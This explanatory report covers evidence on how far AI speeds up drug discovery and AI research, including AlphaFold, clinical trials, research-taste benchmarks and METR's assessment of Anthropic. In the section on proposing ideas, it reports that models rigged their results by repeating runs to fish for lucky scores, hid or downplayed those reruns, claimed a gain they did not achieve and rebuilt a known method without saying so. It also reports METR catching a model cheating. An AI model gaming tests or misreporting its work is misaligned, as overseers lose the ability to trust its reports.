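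Compared with the standstill before 2016, DeepMind's 2020 result was worth decades of progress. But the best score on hard proteins rose by about 20 points from 2016 to 2018, and by about 20 more from 2018 to 2020. A forecast in 2018 that extended the latest two years and ignored the previous fourteen would have been roughly right, but almost nobody made one. In 2020, the rest of the field was still near its 2018 level.

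### What AlphaFold left to laboratories

DeepMind released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Manyika (2026), who oversees research at Google, reports in *Introductory Notes* that more than 3.3 million scientists have used them. Laboratories still determine structures by experiment, often faster than before because they can start from a prediction.

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared 102 predictions directly with X-ray data. They looked at side chains, the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the backbone and often do the chemical work. Where AlphaFold was at least moderately confident, 20% of the side chains differed from the published structure, and 7% clearly contradicted the data, compared with only 2% when laboratories had crystallised the same protein in two different ways. AlphaFold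 also took no account of the small molecules that attach to a protein, which are what most drug designers care about. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and checking important details by experiment.

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report that accuracy on single proteins barely rose in the 2024 CASP contest, probably because most predictions were already as good as the experiments could confirm. Predictions of how proteins fit together had improved enormously in the 2022 contest. But for RNA, a related kind of biological molecule, neural networks still did no better than older methods, and both did badly unless a similar structure was already known. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this is mainly because laboratories have determined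 far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, so the networks have less to learn from.

### From target to approval

A drug company starts by choosing a target, usually a protein that it thinks contributes to a disease. It then looks for a molecule that acts on the target, improves that molecule, and tests it in cells and animals before giving it to people. Phase 1 trials check safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 trials compare the drug with an alternative in hundreds or thousands. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which uses figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports that about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25% to 30% from phase 3.

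AI has most clearly shortened the steps before clinical trials. Insilico Medicine used it to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring. That work took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026). But by November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered by AI. The table shows three of the most advanced candidates.

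| Drug | Condition | Part played by AI | Stage in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped assess more than 13,000 compounds against a known target | FDA decision due by mid-March 2027 |
| Rentosertib | Lung scarring | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3, main results expected in October 2029 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Optimised an antibody | Phase 3, main results expected in late 2028 or early 2029 |

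The psoriasis drug zasocitinib may become the first "AI drug" on the market, but it is weak evidence for AI-led discovery. Nimbus, the company that found it in 2020, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its research president has said he would not call it the "first AI-approved drug". A rival drug with the same target has been on sale since 2022. Zasocitinib seems to be a better molecule, though. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that in a direct comparison it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, against 14% for the rival.

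According to *Redefining drug discovery* (2026), 21 of 24 AI-designed drugs (88%) had passed phase 1 trials by the end of 2023, compared with a historical rate of 40% to 65%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 96%, which just includes the FDA's figure of 70% for drugs in general. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that much of the data came from the companies themselves, which defined "AI-discovered" differently.

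In phase 2 the advantage disappeared. About 40% of the drugs succeeded, close to the usual rate. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and AI has not made companies noticeably better at predicting that. Some drugs have failed in phase 2 or earlier. Recursion's REC-994 showed limited benefit, and Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that Verge Genomics' treatment for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial.

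### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the time taken by the other parts of a calculation limits the gain from speeding up one part. The same is true of any process with sequential stages. Suppose designing a drug takes three years and testing it in people takes seven. If AI makes design a hundred times faster, the three years shrink to eleven days, but the total falls only from ten years to slightly over seven, which makes the whole process 1.4 times as fast.

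In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. In the example p is 0.3, so even instant design would give a gain of only 1/0.7, or 1.43.

The potential speedup for real drugs is similar. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* (2025) gives 10 to 15 years from target to approval, with a median of 8.3 years in clinical development. If everything before the trials took no time, drugs would arrive 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast. Rentosertib entered trials in 2021 and should have its main phase 3 results about eight years later. The roughly three years that AI saved at the start will have made development up to those results about 1.3 times as fast.

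These gains are far smaller than the tenfold speed-up that Dario Amodei predicted in 2024, when he wrote that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. But Amodei was writing about biology as a whole, and Amdahl's law covers only the time a project takes, not its chance of success. At the FDA's rates, about 6 of every 100 drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. Raising the phase 1 rate from 70% to 90% would raise that to 8. Doubling the phase 2 rate instead would raise it to nearly 13, twice as many drugs from the same trials, although none would arrive sooner.

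Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, offer a more useful model of this kind of gain than Amdahl's. They treat scientific productivity as the product of four terms, one each for generating questions, generating ideas, designing experiments and testing, so doubling any one term doubles the output. Medicine could therefore progress much faster even with slow trials if AI became much better at choosing what to test. The phase 2 results so far show no sign of this, but most of those drugs came from the AI of several years ago.

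### How far the slow steps could shrink

Trials could also become faster. People who expect AI to transform medicine point to simulations that replace experiments, robots that run experiments, many experiments done in parallel, and trials with fewer delays.

AlphaFold is the best evidence that simulation can replace experiments, since it replaced many of them with a calculation. Its successor, AlphaFold3, also predicted how small molecules attach to proteins better than any of the competing groups did in the 2024 CASP contest, but the cases were fairly easy and its predictions were often less accurate than an experiment. Simulating whether a drug will help a patient is much harder, because the answer depends on the whole body over months or years. Nobody has a collection of patient outcomes comparable to the protein structures that AlphaFold learned from.

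Robotic laboratories could help collect missing data. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, robots tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After more than 36,000 reactions, the cost of making the protein had fallen by 40%. People still handled the chemicals and improved some of the procedures. The task also suited automation unusually well because each reaction was quick and produced a result a machine could measure.

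Automated results can be wrong in ways that the automation misses. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted in 17 days. Chemists at Princeton and University College London re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. They argued that in most cases the analysis had misidentified what the robots made.

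Early claims about how much AI helps scientists need the same scrutiny. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an AI tool had enabled scientists at a large company to discover 44% more materials and file 39% more patents. Leading economists praised the study, which seemed to offer rare hard evidence from a working laboratory, but outsiders had no access to the company's data. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

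Running experiments in parallel gives more answers in a year but doesn't make any single answer come sooner. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives an average approval chance of 7.9% for drugs entering phase 1. If 30 drugs for a disease each had that chance independently, the chance that at least one would be approved is about 92%. That would be a great gain for patients who now have no treatment, but someone would have to pay for 30 programmes and find enough patients for all of them.

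Reforming trials is the most promising of these ideas because finding patients is already slow. Recruitment for the two GB-0895 trials began in January 2026, and the company expects to finish enrolling all 1,572 people in the first half of 2028. Each patient in the rentosertib trial will receive a year of treatment, but the main results will take about three years. Zasocitinib's effect on the skin shows within 16 weeks, but the drug will have taken about seven years to get from discovery to a decision. In all three cases, much of the wait comes from recruitment, paperwork and running the phases one after another, rather than from biology.

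Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, less than a year after the viral genome was published. Companies overlapped the trial phases, governments paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished, and the disease was so common that the trials produced results within months. Few diseases offer such conditions. Still, if reforms halved the seven years of trials in the earlier example and AI made design a hundred times faster, the whole process would be 2.8 times as fast, compared with 1.4 times without the reforms.

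### Whether AI could replace the scientists

Slow experiments limit the speed of discovery, but they do not require people to lead it. The case for keeping scientists in charge therefore needs other arguments, and the philosopher Alessandra Buccella makes several in Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*.

Buccella points out that AI learns from data that people have collected, and that AlphaFold could not have succeeded without the structures biologists had already determined. The poor results on RNA support this. But Buccella also concludes that AlphaFold merely analyses existing information more efficiently. That goes too far, because nobody knew the structure of the receptor that Lupas and colleagues could not solve without AlphaFold. A machine might also eventually choose and run the experiments that RNA researchers lack.

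Scientists also decide which questions are worth asking. Agrawal and colleagues expect this judgement to be the hardest part of science to automate, especially where data are scarce, but they assume this only for the next ten years or so and do not rule out that AI will acquire it. The drug rentosertib is a partial counterexample. A lead investigator says that nobody had linked its target, a protein called TNIK, to fibrosis before Insilico's software proposed it. In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. People chose the disease, but the software chose the target, which is normally a job for an experienced biologist, and so far the choice looks good.

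The need to check results is a stronger reason to keep people involved for now, as the A-Lab dispute shows. Human checking matters less when an experiment gives a clear answer, as a well-run drug trial does whether a person or an AI designed the drug.

Buccella's deepest objection is that science is a social practice, whose authority comes from people arguing over evidence and agreeing on standards. That is a reason to want scientists to stay in charge, but it would not stop a company from handing a laboratory to machines if they produced better drugs.

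### Robertson's phase change

In the 2003 book *Phase Change*, Douglas Robertson used the term for the radical change that a new instrument makes possible in a science. The telescope, for example, let astronomers study moons that nobody had known existed. The physicist Iulia Georgescu applies the idea to AI in *Science Needs Scientists*, and thinks AlphaFold counts as a phase change partly because its predictions are so easy to use. Researchers in many fields can now look up a protein's shape without being experts in determining it.

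A phase change in Robertson's sense can leave scientists with more to do. The telescope did not put astronomers out of work, and the millions of people who have used AlphaFold's predictions still choose which proteins to study and why. To replace scientists, a machine would have to make those choices too. GPT-5 made some of them in the Ginkgo experiment, where it decided what to test next, although people had set the goal.

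Georgescu thinks the first kind of change could lead towards the second. Older instruments extended what scientists could see or calculate, but AI can combine so many sources that a scientist may be unable to trace how it reached a conclusion. The instrument then begins to shape what scientists believe. Georgescu responds that discovery is different from understanding, and that a theory becomes intelligible only when scientists have the skill to use it. Two readers of the essay asked why another AI system could not have that skill instead. Georgescu's definition doesn't exclude this, but doctors would not understand a disease just because a machine did.

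## Tests of whether AI can invent and judge research ideas

Researchers can usually check an idea in AI faster than one in medicine but more slowly than one in mathematics. A proof checker can't establish that a new training method works, so testing it means training a model and measuring the result. But a small model may train in minutes, and an AI agent can start the run without help. To lead this research, AI would need to propose ideas, choose which experiments to run, run them and judge the results. The tests of 2026 examined different steps, which is why AI beat human experts in some tests and failed badly in others.

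### Running experiments

AI is strongest at running experiments, because most of the work is programming. Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small language model and measures how much faster they can make the program run. A person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Clark reports in *Automating AI Research* that Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026.

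Models are also getting better at helping people with this work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, released four months later. Everyone had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a narrower purpose). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot with a single, easily checked task.

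AI still fails at some of the engineering. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In another test, agents tried to improve small, partly trained models at tasks such as answering questions and writing code. Clark reports that, as of April, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions made by the models' own developers.

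### Proposing ideas

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, tried to beat a strong older method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours on a GPU, the kind of chip used to train AI, and no internet access. They had to do everything from finding an idea to analysing the results.

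Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement with similar training times. A more generous count gives 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower. Sol also seems to have copied older methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement, although the model claimed one.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would score well by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. A person would therefore have to check everything these models reported, which would use up much of the time the models save.

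Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 started to build it but stopped after several bad results. So the models of 2026 had trouble making the idea work as well as coming up with it.

AI proposals also look weak in a larger test. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, which six models wrote from literature ending in 2025, with papers that people published in 2026. The models chose the same topics and general methods as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which ideas came from AI rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chance of success. AI ideas that matched no human paper were rated lowest, so they were probably bad rather than overlooked.

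Both comparisons favour people, because published papers mostly contain the ideas that worked. Other researchers presumably tried to beat the same baseline as SDPO, failed and published nothing. A fairer test would give a group of people the same task and the same 3,000 hours.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave people and models the same tasks and separated choosing experiments from programming them. The person or model under test could only describe an experiment in words and read a report of the result. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist malicious prompts, and each attempt could use one GPU for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and used the best human attempt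 at each task as the standard.

The test measured skill by the computing time needed to reach a given score. If the best human attempt took 40 GPU-hours and a model reached the same score in 20, the model's multiplier would be 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about $280 each, compared with about $9,100 for a person's.

The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. The models' final scores did not accelerate. Relative to the experts' scores, they doubled about every 15 months throughout. The two measures probably differ because progress slows towards the end of a run, so a small advantage in score saves a lot of time. If each doubling of computing time raises the score by 5%, a model that always scores 5% more than the human will reach the human's final score in half the time, which gives it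 a multiplier of 2. AI's skill at choosing experiments therefore took off recently if measured by time saved, which matters a great deal to a company short of chips, but not if measured by the quality of the result.

The tasks also came with a quick and reliable score, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is in the expected direction, but with only four tasks it is not statistically significant, and it overstates the model's disadvantage because the human experts still had the score.

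The best people were still better at judging whether a result was real. They first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In Epoch AI's test, Sol and Fable 5 did repeat their runs, but used the variation to inflate their scores.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, and found no component that was new to the literature. The human submissions contained no new components either, which weakens this evidence against AI. Of the human submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a standard recipe and 8% changed part of a known method. A 40-hour contest with a clear score evidently rewards clever combinations of known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if further gains require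 new ideas.

### Judging ideas without trying them

*TASTE*, which Baig and colleagues published in 2026, tests only judgement. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, models must judge research before its outcome is known, and they score well by agreeing with experts' preferences.

Models were too lenient in a similar test, *SoundnessBench* (2026), which used 327 proposals based on papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Experts who saw only the proposals judged which were sound. Models approved 91% of the sound proposals, but also about 65% of the unsound ones. When told to be much stricter, the models caught about 85% of the unsound proposals. But a score that balances both kinds of mistake rose only from 49% to 57%, so they must have rejected many sound proposals too.

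A model can do well on *TasteVal* even if it judges untried proposals badly, because a good experimenter doesn't have to predict which proposals will work. Suppose 16 proposals compete in a four-round knockout. A judge who picks the best proposal over any rival 60% of the time has a 13% chance (0.6⁴) of picking it in all four rounds, and a judge who does so 75% of the time has a 32% chance. But if each proposal takes an hour to test, a researcher can test all 16 and keep the best, so poor judgement wastes only some computing time.

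*TASTE* and *TasteVal* also use different standards of success. *TASTE* compares models' judgments of proposals with those of experts, who could be wrong when a model disagrees with them. *TasteVal* scores models on what happened in the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the results of 1,173 experiments. The models' errors were about halfway between the error from guessing that the score would stay the same and the lowest error that random variation allows. So models can partly predict what will work, but still learn a lot by trying it.

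*rTaste* (2026) found that agents were better at proposing cheap experiments than at judging their own proposals. Companies seem to have kept people in charge of the judgements that lack quick feedback. The paper cites a METR assessment of four frontier laboratories, in which METR saw no sign that agents were choosing the research agenda or controlling the budget at any of them.

### Whole research projects

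In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested all the steps together. They gave the question behind each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and GPUs for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work on a scale from 1 to 6, as they would for a top conference. They gave one of the agent's papers a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

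The agents completed all the engineering, which surprised most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand. They also started with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but they tested these on tiny, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them as soon as a test failed. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

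An AI reviewer rejected every draft the agents wrote, often for the same reasons that the human authors later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train better AI researchers. Their study could not show that AI reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have seemed just as accurate.

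Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways. Both models are now at least one generation old.

An AI-written paper had already done better with human reviewers in 2025. A system called AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major AI conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The system's makers then withdrew that paper, as they had agreed beforehand. Kirgis and colleagues consider such successes weak evidence because reviewers are inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Workshops also tend to have a lower bar than the main conference. The AI Scientist-v2 paper shows that AI could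 produce something that passes for modest research, but we learn little from it about how often.

Agents have done far better when they had a number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat human experts at such tasks, including improving the training of a small language model and using weaker models to train stronger ones. In an Anthropic project that Clark describes, a researcher gave a team of agents a research direction, and they found techniques that beat a human baseline on an AI safety problem. People had already decided how to measure success in all these cases, whereas in the two unpublished projects the agents had to work out what evidence would answer the question.

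### Patel's argument from mathematics

Patel thinks AI's skill at solving well-defined problems, already shown in mathematics, will matter even more in AI research. Mathematicians mostly want understanding, while an AI company mainly wants a training recipe that works, even if nobody can explain it. Working through thousands of possible improvements would therefore be more valuable to an AI company than working through conjectures is to mathematicians.

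Patel's main example is the transformer, the network design behind most language models, which researchers published in 2017. Many researchers already knew about its central component, attention, which helps a network connect distant parts of a text. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told Patel that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, an AI that has read everything and keeps searching might find the next such combination of known ideas sooner than people would. Clark makes a similar argument. He doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but thinks most progress comes from making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

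Small-scale experiments support Patel's view. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to a small language model's training program in two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut the training time by 11%. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, had not found these improvements by hand. The Anthropic project and the multiplier of 2.3 for Opus 5.5 also fit Patel's view, as does the finding in *TasteVal* that human experts' successes came mostly from combining known methods.

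Epoch AI's test is the best evidence against Patel's view. SDPO is the kind of invention he expects AI to find, a practical method with a score that shows whether it works. Sol and Fable 5 had thousands of GPU-hours to search for something as good and found nothing close to it. Patel could reply that these were mid-2026 models and that mathematics also looked out of reach until shortly before AI succeeded at it. To make that reply convincing, he would need a repeat of the test with newer models and a newer human invention.

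Testing many changes also produces false discoveries. If a noisy test wrongly passes one useless change in twenty, 700 useless changes will produce about 35 apparent improvements. Karpathy confirmed that the improvements his agent found were real, but models that don't account for random variation, or that exploit it, need someone else to do this checking.

The larger difficulty is that a training method that works on a small model may not work on a large one. The agents in the Anthropic project worked at a fairly small scale, and Clark notes that their methods had not yet carried over to a production model. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* calls the evidence mixed. Researchers may learn little about the largest models from small experiments, but they can already make some useful predictions from very small models.

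Suppose agents find 20 improvements on small models and half of them would also help a frontier model. A full training run can take three months or more, so no company can test the 20 one at a time. Someone has to decide which to include, using medium-sized experiments and judgement. Models have done worst on this kind of decision, where feedback is slow and expensive. Human researchers face the same problem and have still made rapid progress, so it does not rule out AI-led research. But it means that searches on small models, which take little compute, can produce more candidates while people still have to choose among them.

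### METR's November update

On 20 November 2026 METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. It based this on its tests of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

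In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, who led the study of unpublished papers with Kirgis, was not surprised. Such tasks are slow to grade and the grades are open to dispute, which makes the abilities they test harder to measure and train.

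Cheating makes even the checkable tasks less informative. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. Time horizons are also uncertain because they are based on uncertain figures for how long the tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in those figures could make any model's horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation, so their growth rate is much better established than their length.

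Equal steps on METR's chart may not mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks get only slightly more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder outside that range. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A burst of progress on the chart could come from models passing through the 2-to-30-minute range.

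The horizons may also be a poor guide to ordinary work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google published on the length of real tasks their models complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation, and some from comparing tidy test problems with messy projects. But forecasters could be wrong by a similar factor if they assume that a model can do a month of research because it can do a month-long test problem.

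## The measured speed-up of AI research at Anthropic

Tests give only indirect evidence of how much AI speeds up research inside an AI company. Anthropic has published figures about its own staff, and in 2026 it let METR spend eleven weeks examining its internal data. The resulting estimates range from less than 2 times to 12 times, partly because some are of research uplift (how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it) and others are of the speed-up of progress (how many times faster the models improve). Uplift is normally larger, because improving models also requires computing power, and an AI assistant does not give a company more chips.

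### Anthropic's own figures

Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. These percentages measure how much of the code Claude writes, but not how much the code mattered or how long people spent directing Claude and checking its work.

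In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years before it began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines regardless of quality. Some of the new code does jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But the company did not gain four years of research, because it would hardly have spent that much of an engineer's time on those fixes.

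Faster coding has also made human code review a bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which applies to software development as well as to clinical trials.

Anthropic has less evidence about research judgement. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had made a poor choice, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Claude Mythos Preview, released about five months later. Using only poor choices favoured the models. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The test is evidence that models are improving at these decisions, but it doesn't show that they make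 them better than researchers do.

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic found this plausible but thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

### Why self-reports are a weak guide

The best-known reason to distrust such answers is a trial that METR ran in early 2025. METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced open-source developers to use AI on each task. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reports that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Part of the slowdown came from inexperience with the tools, and the models were far weaker than today's. The result is therefore weak evidence of how useful AI is now, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

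METR tried to repeat the trial, but reported in a February update (METR, 2026) that the new data were missing many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably many of the keenest AI users. The estimate was therefore likely too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. As the tools improved, developers' reluctance to work without AI eventually ruled out this kind of trial, which had been the most reliable method.

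Surveys are still possible, but the answers depend on the wording of the questions. When METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed their work, the median answers were that it made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Finishing three small tasks in the time of one does not necessarily produce three times the value. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, close to when METR's trial found that developers worked more slowly with AI. The trial involved different people doing different work, but the contrast suggests some caution about survey answers.

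Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a stricter way to interpret Anthropic's survey. Under this reading, a fourfold uplift means that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, with no loss of quality. The speed-up would have to apply to meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. In April, the essay described such a speed-up as very unlikely.

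### Kwa's estimate from lines of code

Kwa tried to estimate the uplift without relying on how fast anyone felt. He started from the eightfold rise in merged code and assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI. He then used a standard economic formula, called Cobb-Douglas, in which research output is

code^0.5 × other work^0.5.

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by the square root of 8, or 2.83 times.

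The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning and interpreting experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero, because an extra left shoe is useless, while butter and margarine have a high σ. Nobody knows σ for AI research, so Kwa tried a range of values.

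| σ | Implied speed-up of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly depends on how well code can replace other work, because researchers adjust how they spend their time. If code is a poor replacement, they spend less of the day coding, so they must be coding 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and the time they save goes into the rest of the job. If code is a good replacement, they code for most of the day, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount.

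The assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before is much shakier. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the eightfold rise shrinks to a 4.4-fold rise, and the uplift falls to about 2. Researchers may also write code that adds little to their research, because coding is now quick and fun.

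Kwa's estimate could also be too low, because he assumed that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other half of the job 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. He settled on about 2.5 but warned that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

With the same number of chips, an uplift of 2.5 would make models improve less than 2.5 times as fast. Kwa cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. By this formula, if computing power stayed the same, an uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of about 3.5.

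### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but received free access to Anthropic's models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

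Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The team was not unanimous, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal index, the AECI. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

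The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later rise look larger than it was.

METR had scores for unreleased Anthropic models, which outsiders lacked when they argued over Mythos Preview in the spring. It dated each model from the day most employees could use it. With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out, since including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew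 METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. So the spring probably brought at least some lasting acceleration, whether or not there was also a jump.

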